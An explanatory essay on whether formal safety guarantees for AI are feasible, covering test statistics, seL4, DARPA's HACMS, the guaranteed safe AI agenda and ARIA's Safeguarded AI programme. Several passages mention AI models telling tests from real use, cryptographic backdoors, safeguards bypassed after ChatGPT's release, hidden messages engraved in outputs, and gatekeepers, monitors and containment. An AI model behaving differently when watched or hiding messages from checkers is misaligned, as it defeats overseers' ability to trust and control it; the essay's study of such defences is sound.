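# Formal safety guarantees for AI: whether they are feasible and whether AI businesses need them

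## What a formal safety guarantee is

A formal safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a safety specification or violates it with at most a stated probability. Engineers have produced such proofs for operating-system kernels, compilers and drone control software, and some researchers now want them for AI. AI models learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules programmers wrote out, so developers judge their safety mainly by testing.

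People disagree about whether formal guarantees are feasible for AI, whether AI businesses need them, and whether capability scaling (making models more capable with more computing power, more data or better methods) should wait until they exist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that research could plausibly deliver guarantees for AI systems that remain competitive. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, makes the economic case for them. It proposes a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output through only if it is shown to meet the specification, and predicts that this would open up commercial work where reliability matters.

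Each claim can be true without the others. Proofs might be feasible but find few buyers, since companies have bought unproved software for decades. Some customers might need proofs that nobody can supply, and AI would then not be sold in those markets. The case for a pause could rest on the danger of the models alone, whatever customers want. Proofs that cover only small components could be feasible but would not be enough for a government to decide when to end a pause.

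### Testing and proof

A test shows what a system does on one input, while a proof is based on a description of the system and covers every input. The *Communications of the ACM* article *seL4*, about a formally verified operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference with a one-line program that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, then 8 and 16, runs every line and branch without a failure, but the program still crashes when the larger number is zero, as with −1 and 0.

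With 32-bit integers, there are about 18 billion billion pairs to try. Instead of trying them, someone attempting a proof has to show that the divisor is never zero. They can't, and the step that fails points to the bug. Once the programmer adds a check for zero, a proof can rule out division by zero for every pair. It doesn't rule out other faults, such as dividing the most negative 32-bit integer by −1, which gives a number too large to store.

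Tests can support a claim about probability. If a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So passing all of 10,000 tests supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and supporting a claim of one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests with no failures.

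Aviation ran into this limit long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in ten billion hours. Engineers would have to run one copy of a system that just met this target for more than a million years to expect a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

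*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the result supports a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that answers a million such requests could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers. Tests are still useful for finding common harms. If a harm occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, but a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requires 299,572. Prompts written from the same template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, because a model tends to treat them alike. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

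All these figures hold only if deployment resembles the tests. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, because failures may occur on inputs that testers rarely try but users often send. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models, unlike flight software, can distinguish tests from real use and now do so more often, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

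### A car that must be able to stop

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from a specification, a world model and a verifier. The example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle shows what each does.

The specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. In this example, the car must not hit the obstacle. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's outputs affect it. Here, it assumes that the brakes work at once and slow the car at a constant rate of a m/s². A car at speed v then needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. Under this world model, the car meets the specification if it keeps a distance d of at least v²/(2a) from the obstacle. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres.

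The verifier is the procedure that checks whether a system meets its specification under the world model. If the car's controller brakes fully as soon as the gap has shrunk to v²/(2a), the verifier has to show that this is always soon enough. The spare distance is d − v²/(2a). While the car brakes, d shrinks by v metres per second, and the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate because v falls by a each second. The spare distance therefore stays constant. It was not negative when braking began, so it is not negative when the car stops, which means the car has not hit the obstacle. The proof does not depend on a particular value of v, so it holds for every speed.

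A proof certificate is a record of those steps in a formal language. A small trusted program can check it, so people don't have to trust whoever found the proof. A language model can therefore search for proofs and get many of them wrong at little risk, because the checker rejects the bad ones, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*).

A sound verifier never approves a system that breaks the specification, and a complete verifier approves every system that meets it. A verifier that approved only cars keeping 100 metres at speeds up to 20 m/s would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject a safe car that keeps 40. A verifier that approved every car would be complete but useless. Ordinary testing is closer to this second verifier, because it passes safe controllers but also passes unsafe ones whose faults the tests happened to miss.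 Safety requires a sound verifier, even if it is incomplete and therefore rejects some good systems.

If rain reduces the maximum braking to 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It has only 40, so it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The proof is still valid because every step follows from the world model, but that model describes a dry road.

An engineer can fix this by assuming the weakest braking the car will ever have. With 3 m/s² in the world model, the proof covers the wet road and any road with better grip, but the car must now leave 67 metres even when the road is dry. If ice allows only 1 m/s², the distance grows to 200 metres, which would be impractical in town. More pessimistic assumptions make the guarantee more trustworthy but the system less useful. The assumptions must also cover every relevant factor. For example, a half-second delay before the brakes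 respond adds ten metres to the stopping distance, and a cautious assumption about the road surface doesn't account for that delay.

### Kinds of guarantee

The braking proof is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every case that the world model allows. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper limit on the chance of failure. If the road allows braking of less than 5 m/s² on at most one stop in 10,000, a car that keeps a distance of 40 metres at 20 m/s has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision at each stop. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both kinds. When nobody can find a proof, they also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of the upper limit that approaches the true value as the computer runs longer.

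They give a simple formula for how doubts about the world model weaken a worst-case proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if a car's controller acts ten times a second and its world model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96% after one hour and below 3% after 100 hours. The car may be much safer than this lower bound, but the proof doesn't show that it is. A proof can replace testing the program, but the one-in-a-million figure must still come from observing real roads. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes about 3 million independent observations without an error.

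Guarantees also differ in what they cover. A guarantee may cover the trained model, for instance by establishing that the car's vision model still reports a pedestrian when every pixel of a given photograph changes slightly. It may cover a single action, such as a command to accelerate, which a checker examines before the car carries it out. It may cover something the AI produces, such as a braking program that runs without the AI once written. The most ambitious guarantees cover the whole deployed system, such as the car with its tyres and sensors, driving in traffic.

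Proving one of these guarantees does not establish the others. A vision model's output can stay the same under small changes to one photograph, yet the model can still miss a pedestrian in fog. A correct braking program can still fail to prevent a crash if the car's sensor gives the wrong distance. A proof that nobody comes to harm needs a world model because it concerns outcomes, while a proof that only relates a network's inputs to its outputs does not. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a proof about an action or artefact holds even if nobody can interpret the AI that produced it, because the verifier examines the AI's output.

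### What engineers proved before AI

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so any fault in it can bring down the rest of the system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes, so the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, counts 7,500 verified lines of C, which exclude the start-up code.

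The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Kleppmann calculates that the total comes to half a person-day per line of code, though AI has since begun to reduce the effort such proofs take. Verifying the kernel again after adding one feature, which touched less than 5% of the code, took about another person-year.

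Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The team found another 144 during verification. Many were typing slips or misreadings of the specification, and a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. They also acknowledge that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want, though a specification one third the length of the code is easier to inspect. The *Communications of the ACM* article adds that functional correctness does not make a system secure for all purposes, because security depends on the whole system, including its users.

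Engineers can also prove some of what the seL4 team assumed, such as the correctness of a compiler. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and a faulty one can make a correct program behave incorrectly. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces is equivalent to the source. The paper is mainly about a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that used such methods on vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an optionally piloted helicopter.

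At the start of HACMS, a red team of professional hackers spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt much of its software and proved, among other things, that the new software discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The red team got another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, that verified components also withstood sustained attack on a crewed helicopter.

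Six weeks of failed attacks are good evidence, but they are still a test and have the same limits as any other test. The rules excluded physical access, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. The proofs also did not cover jamming. They guaranteed that the quadcopter would act on a valid message that reached it, but a jammer can stop the message from arriving.

Fisher and colleagues name several reasons why verification had become practical, including faster processors, better automation, and the decision to develop code and proof together instead of verifying finished programs. The seL4 team also developed them together, keeping concurrency to a minimum because it makes proofs much harder. A neural network can't be developed this way because it comes out of training finished, with millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody chose for ease of proof.

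## The proposal to deploy AI only behind proofs

One way round this difficulty is to leave the network as it is and check what it produces. Under guaranteed safe AI, a verifier must approve either the AI system in advance or each of its outputs before it takes effect. David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this family of proposals in 2024. Dalrymple was then running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Their position paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

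### The three parts and their grades

The world model describes what could happen as a result of something the AI might do. It has to be detailed enough for the specification, because nobody can check a rule about pedestrians against a model that contains only a road. It doesn't have to make exact predictions. It gives a probability when engineers know how often something happens, such as a sensor failing, and otherwise lists the possibilities, which the verifier then has to check in full. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possibilities for human behaviour, since a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking.

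The specification classifies each of these possible futures as acceptable or unacceptable. It can also cap the probability of the unacceptable ones, and the paper recommends that society choose this cap through public deliberation.

The verifier takes the world model, the specification and either the AI system or one of its outputs. It returns a proof certificate, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or neither.

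Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a learned black-box simulator; 2: machine-learned causal models that people can only test; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
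| Specification | 0: none | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written rules that people have audited part by part; 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
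| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1–5: tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that look inside the model; 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: the same, with a known margin of error after a finite time; 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The braking proof would score 3 for its specification and 10 for its verifier. A system can use models of different levels, such as a very strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

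The paper is not entirely consistent about how high a verifier must score. It requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but its definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits estimates that become exact only in the limit, which belong at level 6 or 7. A system could therefore be deployed as guaranteed safe without anyone knowing how far the estimate is from the truth. Dalrymple's programme aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9.

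### The case against relying on tests

Besides the statistical limits of testing, Dalrymple and colleagues worry about attackers. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may be better at finding dangerous ones than the testers were. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple adds in a 2024 thesis for the ARIA programme that users build software that calls a model over and over, which creates far more situations than any tester can try.

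Conditions can also change after the tests. For example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Powerful AI would change the world it operates in, so its developers should expect this problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues still value tests, especially when engineers combine them with some understanding of the system. For example, if two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it only once in a million. But fog that blinds both sensors would mean their failures aren't independent, and testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal that.

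These are good reasons to think that tests alone can't give a strong guarantee, but they don't establish that proofs can. A world model contains assumptions too. The authors reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. That is evidence for the value of understanding what you build, but bridge engineers achieved this improvement without formal verification.

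### The "only path" argument

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Both later co-authored Dalrymple's paper.

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Suppose the axioms fully describe a computer, and the statement is that its software never reveals a password. If the statement has no proof, it must be false in some structure that fits the description. They conclude that, because a computer has only finitely many states, there must be a way to make it reveal the password. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. They add that people need to have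 the actual proof, because the alternative is to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

The first step is right for a finite machine, even without Gödel, because checking every state would either find a violation or complete a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof or a flaw may therefore exist that neither people nor AI can find. The theorem also applies only to the description of the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

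So the argument shows that people can't be certain a system is safe without a proof, but a system without one may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one where humanity is extremely confident that it is. Proof may be the only way to get that confidence, but whether to accept less depends on how much risk people will tolerate.

The proposed infrastructure goes well beyond a checker around one AI. Software would carry a proof that it obeys certain rules, an idea called proof-carrying code that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Chips would not run software without such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without one. A terrorist who wanted an AI to design and spread a virus would then meet a barrier at every stage, from the design software to the drone. The plan also depends on international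 politics, because governments would have to require these checks of every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks are good at learning, they argue, but once a network has discovered a method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently. AI would write that code, either directly or by examining the trained network and extracting its method. In 2023 they acknowledged that AI could not yet verify code well enough for this. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require networks to be replaced with code, because their verifier can check a network's outputs instead.

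### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

Both proposals leave most of the proving to AI, including AI that nobody trusts. They can do so because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. A checker only has to confirm that each step in one string follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so its work grows in proportion to the length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that is only 300 lines of Python. People can read that much code, unlike the billions of numerical settings in a model.

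A skilled searcher can also split the problem into parts. Suppose a proof has two halves, and each half is one of 2²⁰ possible strings. Searching for the whole proof means trying up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the AI guesses the statement that links the halves, it can search for each half separately, trying up to about 2.1 million strings in total. A wrong guess wastes time but can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the checker still examines the finished proof.

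Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". The AI could still choose any answer that meets the specification.

Dalrymple gives the example of a protective mask in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026. A design could meet every requirement on cost, weight and efficiency and still have a hidden message engraved in it. He proposes adding perhaps fifty tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, until only one design is best. The AI must then prove that its answer is that design, which leaves no room for a message. He guesses that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

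As AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to focus more on the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to concentrate there, because the proof checker takes both as given.

### A power-grid plan at the gatekeeper

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists real-time power dispatch (deciding how much each power station should generate) as a possible use for a gatekeeper. For example, an AI controller could plan the next half-hour for a national grid.

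Much of the work comes before any plan. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model that covers how much each station can produce, how fast it can change its output and how much power each line can carry. In the model, demand for the half-hour is between 30 and 32 gigawatts (GW), and any one station can fail, including the largest, which supplies 1.2 GW. The specification requires supply to match demand and every line to stay within its limit. Experts audit both the world model and the specification.

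The controller proposes to generate 31 GW and keep 1.5 GW in reserve at other stations. A second AI looks for a proof but finds a counterexample, in which demand reaches 32 GW, the largest station fails and the rest can supply only 31.3 GW. The controller tries again with 2.3 GW in reserve, which leaves 32.1 GW after the same failure. This time the second AI finds a proof that covers every demand level in the range, each possible single failure and every line. The checker confirms the certificate, and the gatekeeper sends the plan to the power stations.

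The proof doesn't cover two failures in the same half-hour. If the chance of that is at most one in a million under the world model, so is the chance that the plan violates the specification. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the chance of a violation over a whole year is at most about 1.8%.

Sometimes the second AI will find neither a proof nor a counterexample. The plan may be unsafe, or safe but too complicated to prove in the time available. The gatekeeper can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects the plan. But it can't stop there, because the grid needs a plan every half-hour. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, which is unsafe without a controller while it is moving.

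The thesis therefore includes a backup policy, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. On the grid, the backup might keep extra gas-fired stations running at part load, which would cost more but cover two failures instead of one.

The grid also needs the backup when a valid proof stops applying. If demand climbs to 32.5 GW, the world model was wrong, and the certificate no longer holds for the real grid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that compare incoming data with the world model and switch to the backup when the two disagree. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period at a time, which makes the proof easier because it only has to cover that period.

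In this design, a weak AI prover raises the cost of running the grid without making it more dangerous. If the search for a proof fails half the time, operators pay for an AI controller and still run the costlier backup half the time. To make these failures less common, the thesis proposed training controllers to be easy to verify.

### The Safeguarded AI programme, 2024–2026

In a 2024 tender notice, ARIA described a £59 million programme to explore whether formal verification of AI safety is possible. The programme's thesis divided the work into three tracks, each meant to answer a common doubt. One track would build a language for world models and specifications, with a checker for certificates, to answer people who think real-world safety can't be defined formally. A machine-learning track would train controllers that provably met their specifications and still outperformed ordinary ones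 in simulation. An applications track would get an organisation to use such a system in practice.

Dalrymple also wanted to make the leading AI powers more willing to restrict their use of AI. He modelled them as players in a game, each deciding whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. If the restriction lasted decades and gave up nearly all the profits of AI, each player would prefer to race whatever the others did. If it lasted less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did too. He estimated that the players then expected 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6%. These figures were assumptions in a simplified model, so they illustrate how agreement might come about but are not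 evidence that it would.

ARIA (2024) opened the applications track with a call offering £5.4 million for ten teams, and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. For the machine-learning track, ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and intended to give £18 million to one non-profit. It issued the call for those proposals in June 2025 and cancelled the track in November.

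Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop, and that he would probably select none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop at once, he agreed.

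ARIA stopped the track because others were making fast technical progress on the same abilities, not because of a technical failure. It stopped before paying anyone to carry out the main experiment, so the track produced no evidence on whether a provably safe controller can outperform an ordinary one.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications track, which would have deployed guaranteed systems in physical infrastructure. Its programme page gives a partly political reason. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not openly release high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had shown this hypothesis to be false. A gatekeeper only constrains the people who choose to use it, so it offers little protection against someone who can run an equally capable model without one.

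According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme moved the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof because AI had advanced faster than expected. It also shifted its aim from changing how the world deploys AI to making society more resilient, because timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The tools include a shared database where many AI agents can work on proofs at once, and which can reject theorems submitted without proofs. They will be applied first to cybersecurity, then to power grids and other physical systems as the tools mature. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

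The programme thus keeps the gatekeeper as an engineering design, and Ammann still describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a certified backup. But the programme no longer expects governments and companies to agree in time to put all powerful AI behind a gatekeeper.

### Dalrymple's change of view

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in spring 2026, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, since directors typically serve three years and can extend by two. Dalrymple had served almost three, so his departure alone is weak evidence of whether he still believed in the plan.

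In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says he still considers the method technically feasible and thinks engineers could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least 20 or 30 years. He objects to the timing and the politics. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032, but he now says the method would have to be ready already to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence.

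On the politics, he cites reports of a large Chinese effort to replace the chipmaking machines of ASML, the Dutch company that makers of the most advanced chips depend on. He argues that if China's leaders have good reason to expect this effort to succeed, they have little reason to agree to a slowdown, even if it ultimately fails. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models from the general public, because both could keep racing under such a deal. A major accident might also make a slowdown possible again.

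He has also changed his mind about AI itself. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he explains that from 2016 to 2023 he took AlphaZero, a system that mastered board games without studying human play, as strong evidence that an AI can have strategic ability without moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes it much easier to build an AI that behaves well.

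He now puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. His main evidence is his own conversations with successive models, which seem to him to be growing wiser. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on, so others have little reason to adopt his figure. Despite his low estimate, he doesn't expect people to stay in charge. In January, while he was still director, he told the Guardian that AI could outcompete humans in every domain they need in order to keep control of their civilisation (Milmo, 2026, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*). By July he was calling a gradual loss of human power inevitable, and not necessarily bad.

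Dalrymple still sees a use for proofs. He expects some AIs to go rogue but many more to behave well, and he wants the well-behaved ones to have tools for proving things to each other so they can form a defensive coalition. That plan depends on most AIs already being trustworthy, whereas he designed the gatekeeper for AI that nobody could trust.

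## Whether the world and safety can be written as mathematics

Dalrymple still considers guaranteed safe AI technically feasible, but other researchers doubt it. Most of their objections concern the world model and the specification, because a proof assumes both are correct. A checker can confirm every step of the braking proof, but not that the road is dry or that avoiding obstacles is all people want from a car.

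### Proofs about models

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. His *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and the real world. He argues that mathematics can connect the first three but can't connect the program to the world. Adding a world model doesn't solve this, he says, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

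A space mission can fail for many reasons that a proof about its software doesn't cover. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one estimate attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would only lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

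Advocates of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact, like the assumption of weak braking, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. Suppose a heater warms a room by at most 2°C a minute, and the room starts between 18 and 20°C. A model that allows any rise from 0 to 2°C each minute is crude, but it is enough to prove that the room will be no hotter than 40°C after ten minutes. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact starting temperature or how the air circulates.

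Let a(x) be the model's description of a real state x. The model is conservative in the required sense if it allows a move from a(x) to a(y) whenever the world can move from x to y. Every real sequence of events then has a counterpart in the model, so if no sequence in the model ends in a forbidden state, no real sequence does.

But these limits often loosen over time. After an hour, the same model allows temperatures up to 140°C, which is too high to be a useful safety limit. This is another reason to approve a system for only a limited period at a time.

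Conservative models address the objection that no model is exact, but not Hatfield-Dodds's objection. The claim that the heater never exceeds 2°C a minute is still a claim about the world. Only measurement can support it, and a fire would make it false.

Engineers can also make the guarantee allow for uncertainty about the model, but they can only do this well for errors they have thought of. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have ruled out this collapse unless the model included ship collisions.

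Monitoring can catch some surprises of this kind. A guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, so a monitor is still useful, though one critic asks why anyone with a real guarantee would need one. How much monitoring helps depends on how quickly harm follows. A grid operator may have time to switch to a backup, but a laboratory can't recall a virus that has already spread.

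### Missing rules and missing measurements

Engineers have reliable equations for brakes and power lines, but biologists and social scientists have none as complete. Some advocates of formal guarantees reply that known physics covers everything in ordinary life. Dalrymple and colleagues propose world models that are provably sound simplifications of physical law, and note that the main gap in current theory, quantum gravity, seems irrelevant to today's AI.

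We can know the laws of physics without being able to calculate what follows from them. Engineers design aircraft wings without simulating their particles. They use different approximations for fluids, friction and semiconductors, and calibrate them with experiments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says they "remain challenging to construct".

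Another reply is that people can design systems to be easy to verify. Nobody can analyse every possible bridge, but engineers have rules for building bridges that stand, and a computer could check a proof that a new design follows them. This would catch honest mistakes. But an AI trying to make a bridge collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still falls, because people wrote the rules for engineers who want their bridges to stand. The reply also applies only to things people design, so it doesn't cover the human body.

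Society is even harder to model mathematically. A proof that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation would need a model of anyone who might read the answer, because the user might put it in a private email or a political speech. Specifying what counts as misinformation is no easier, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

Some advocates concede this. They recommend guaranteed safe AI for non-chaotic areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and don't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues were more ambitious. Their examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and an AI that stabilises the climate.

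Advocates say guarantees are urgent because general-purpose AI is dangerous, but people mostly use that AI through natural language, where some advocates think guarantees are infeasible. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by never letting a dangerous AI talk to people and accepting only plans that a computer can check. That may be a sensible way to use such an AI, but it rules out using it as a chatbot.

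Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become powerful enough to threaten humanity, good enough world models must be possible, because such an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an AI attacking humanity needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's world model might also be inside a network that nobody can read.

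Even a model with complete rules needs data to start from. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes, and the data would describe only one person's brain at one moment. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

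Sometimes, though, a useful guarantee needs very little data. A weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed and x its distance from the rest position. The energy never changes and ½mv² can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If we know an upper limit on the energy, we can therefore calculate how far the weight could ever move from rest, without knowing where it started. Physicists know many such shortcuts for simple systems, but nobody has found one that shows a brain or an economy will stay within safe limits.

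AI might speed up the modelling by reading the scientific literature, drafting models and looking for gaps in them. Critics reply that experts have already spent millions of hours on these sciences, so AI that only matches an expert won't transform them. This argument underrates what many fast copies of an expert could do, and AI has already advanced quickly enough that ARIA changed its plans. But some new experiments will still be needed, however fast AI can reason.

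Hatfield-Dodds also objects that AI models are far too large to verify. This matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks a model's outputs. His other objection is to the idea that AI could write verified software instead of acting in the world itself. He welcomes such software but doubts that it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond with robots that run only programs that come with proofs, but someone would still have to decide what must be proved about those programs.

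### A provably harmless DNA sequence

The critics' hardest example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs from these machines, and also wrote that AI would only produce designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would cover how molecular structure relates to disease.

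Taken literally, this means predicting what a sequence would do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a stripped-down cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year, even if each were that simple, would take almost a billion billion times as much work, not counting interactions between cells. The simulation would also have to cover more than one body, because people differ in their genes and immunity.

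Much of the biology is also unknown. Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, about 40% of RNA is unknown, and scientists recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles but have little idea what it does.

A loose limit on the risk would not help much against an attacker. If a synthesiser lets through 1% of dangerous orders, someone can keep placing them until one succeeds.

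Advocates reply that a narrower property may be enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, they would try to prove that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A computer would model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a tiny patch of membrane. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to model, which is a lot of chemistry but much less than simulating a body.

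The model must still be right about every pair, and about proteins that work only in combination. Advocates acknowledge that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The test would not rule out a toxin that acts from outside the cell or a virus that destroys crops.

A synthesiser could instead come with a proof that it never makes certain known pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as an early goal. The specification can then be written as a comparison between strings of letters, and the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the body. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had put on the list of pathogens.

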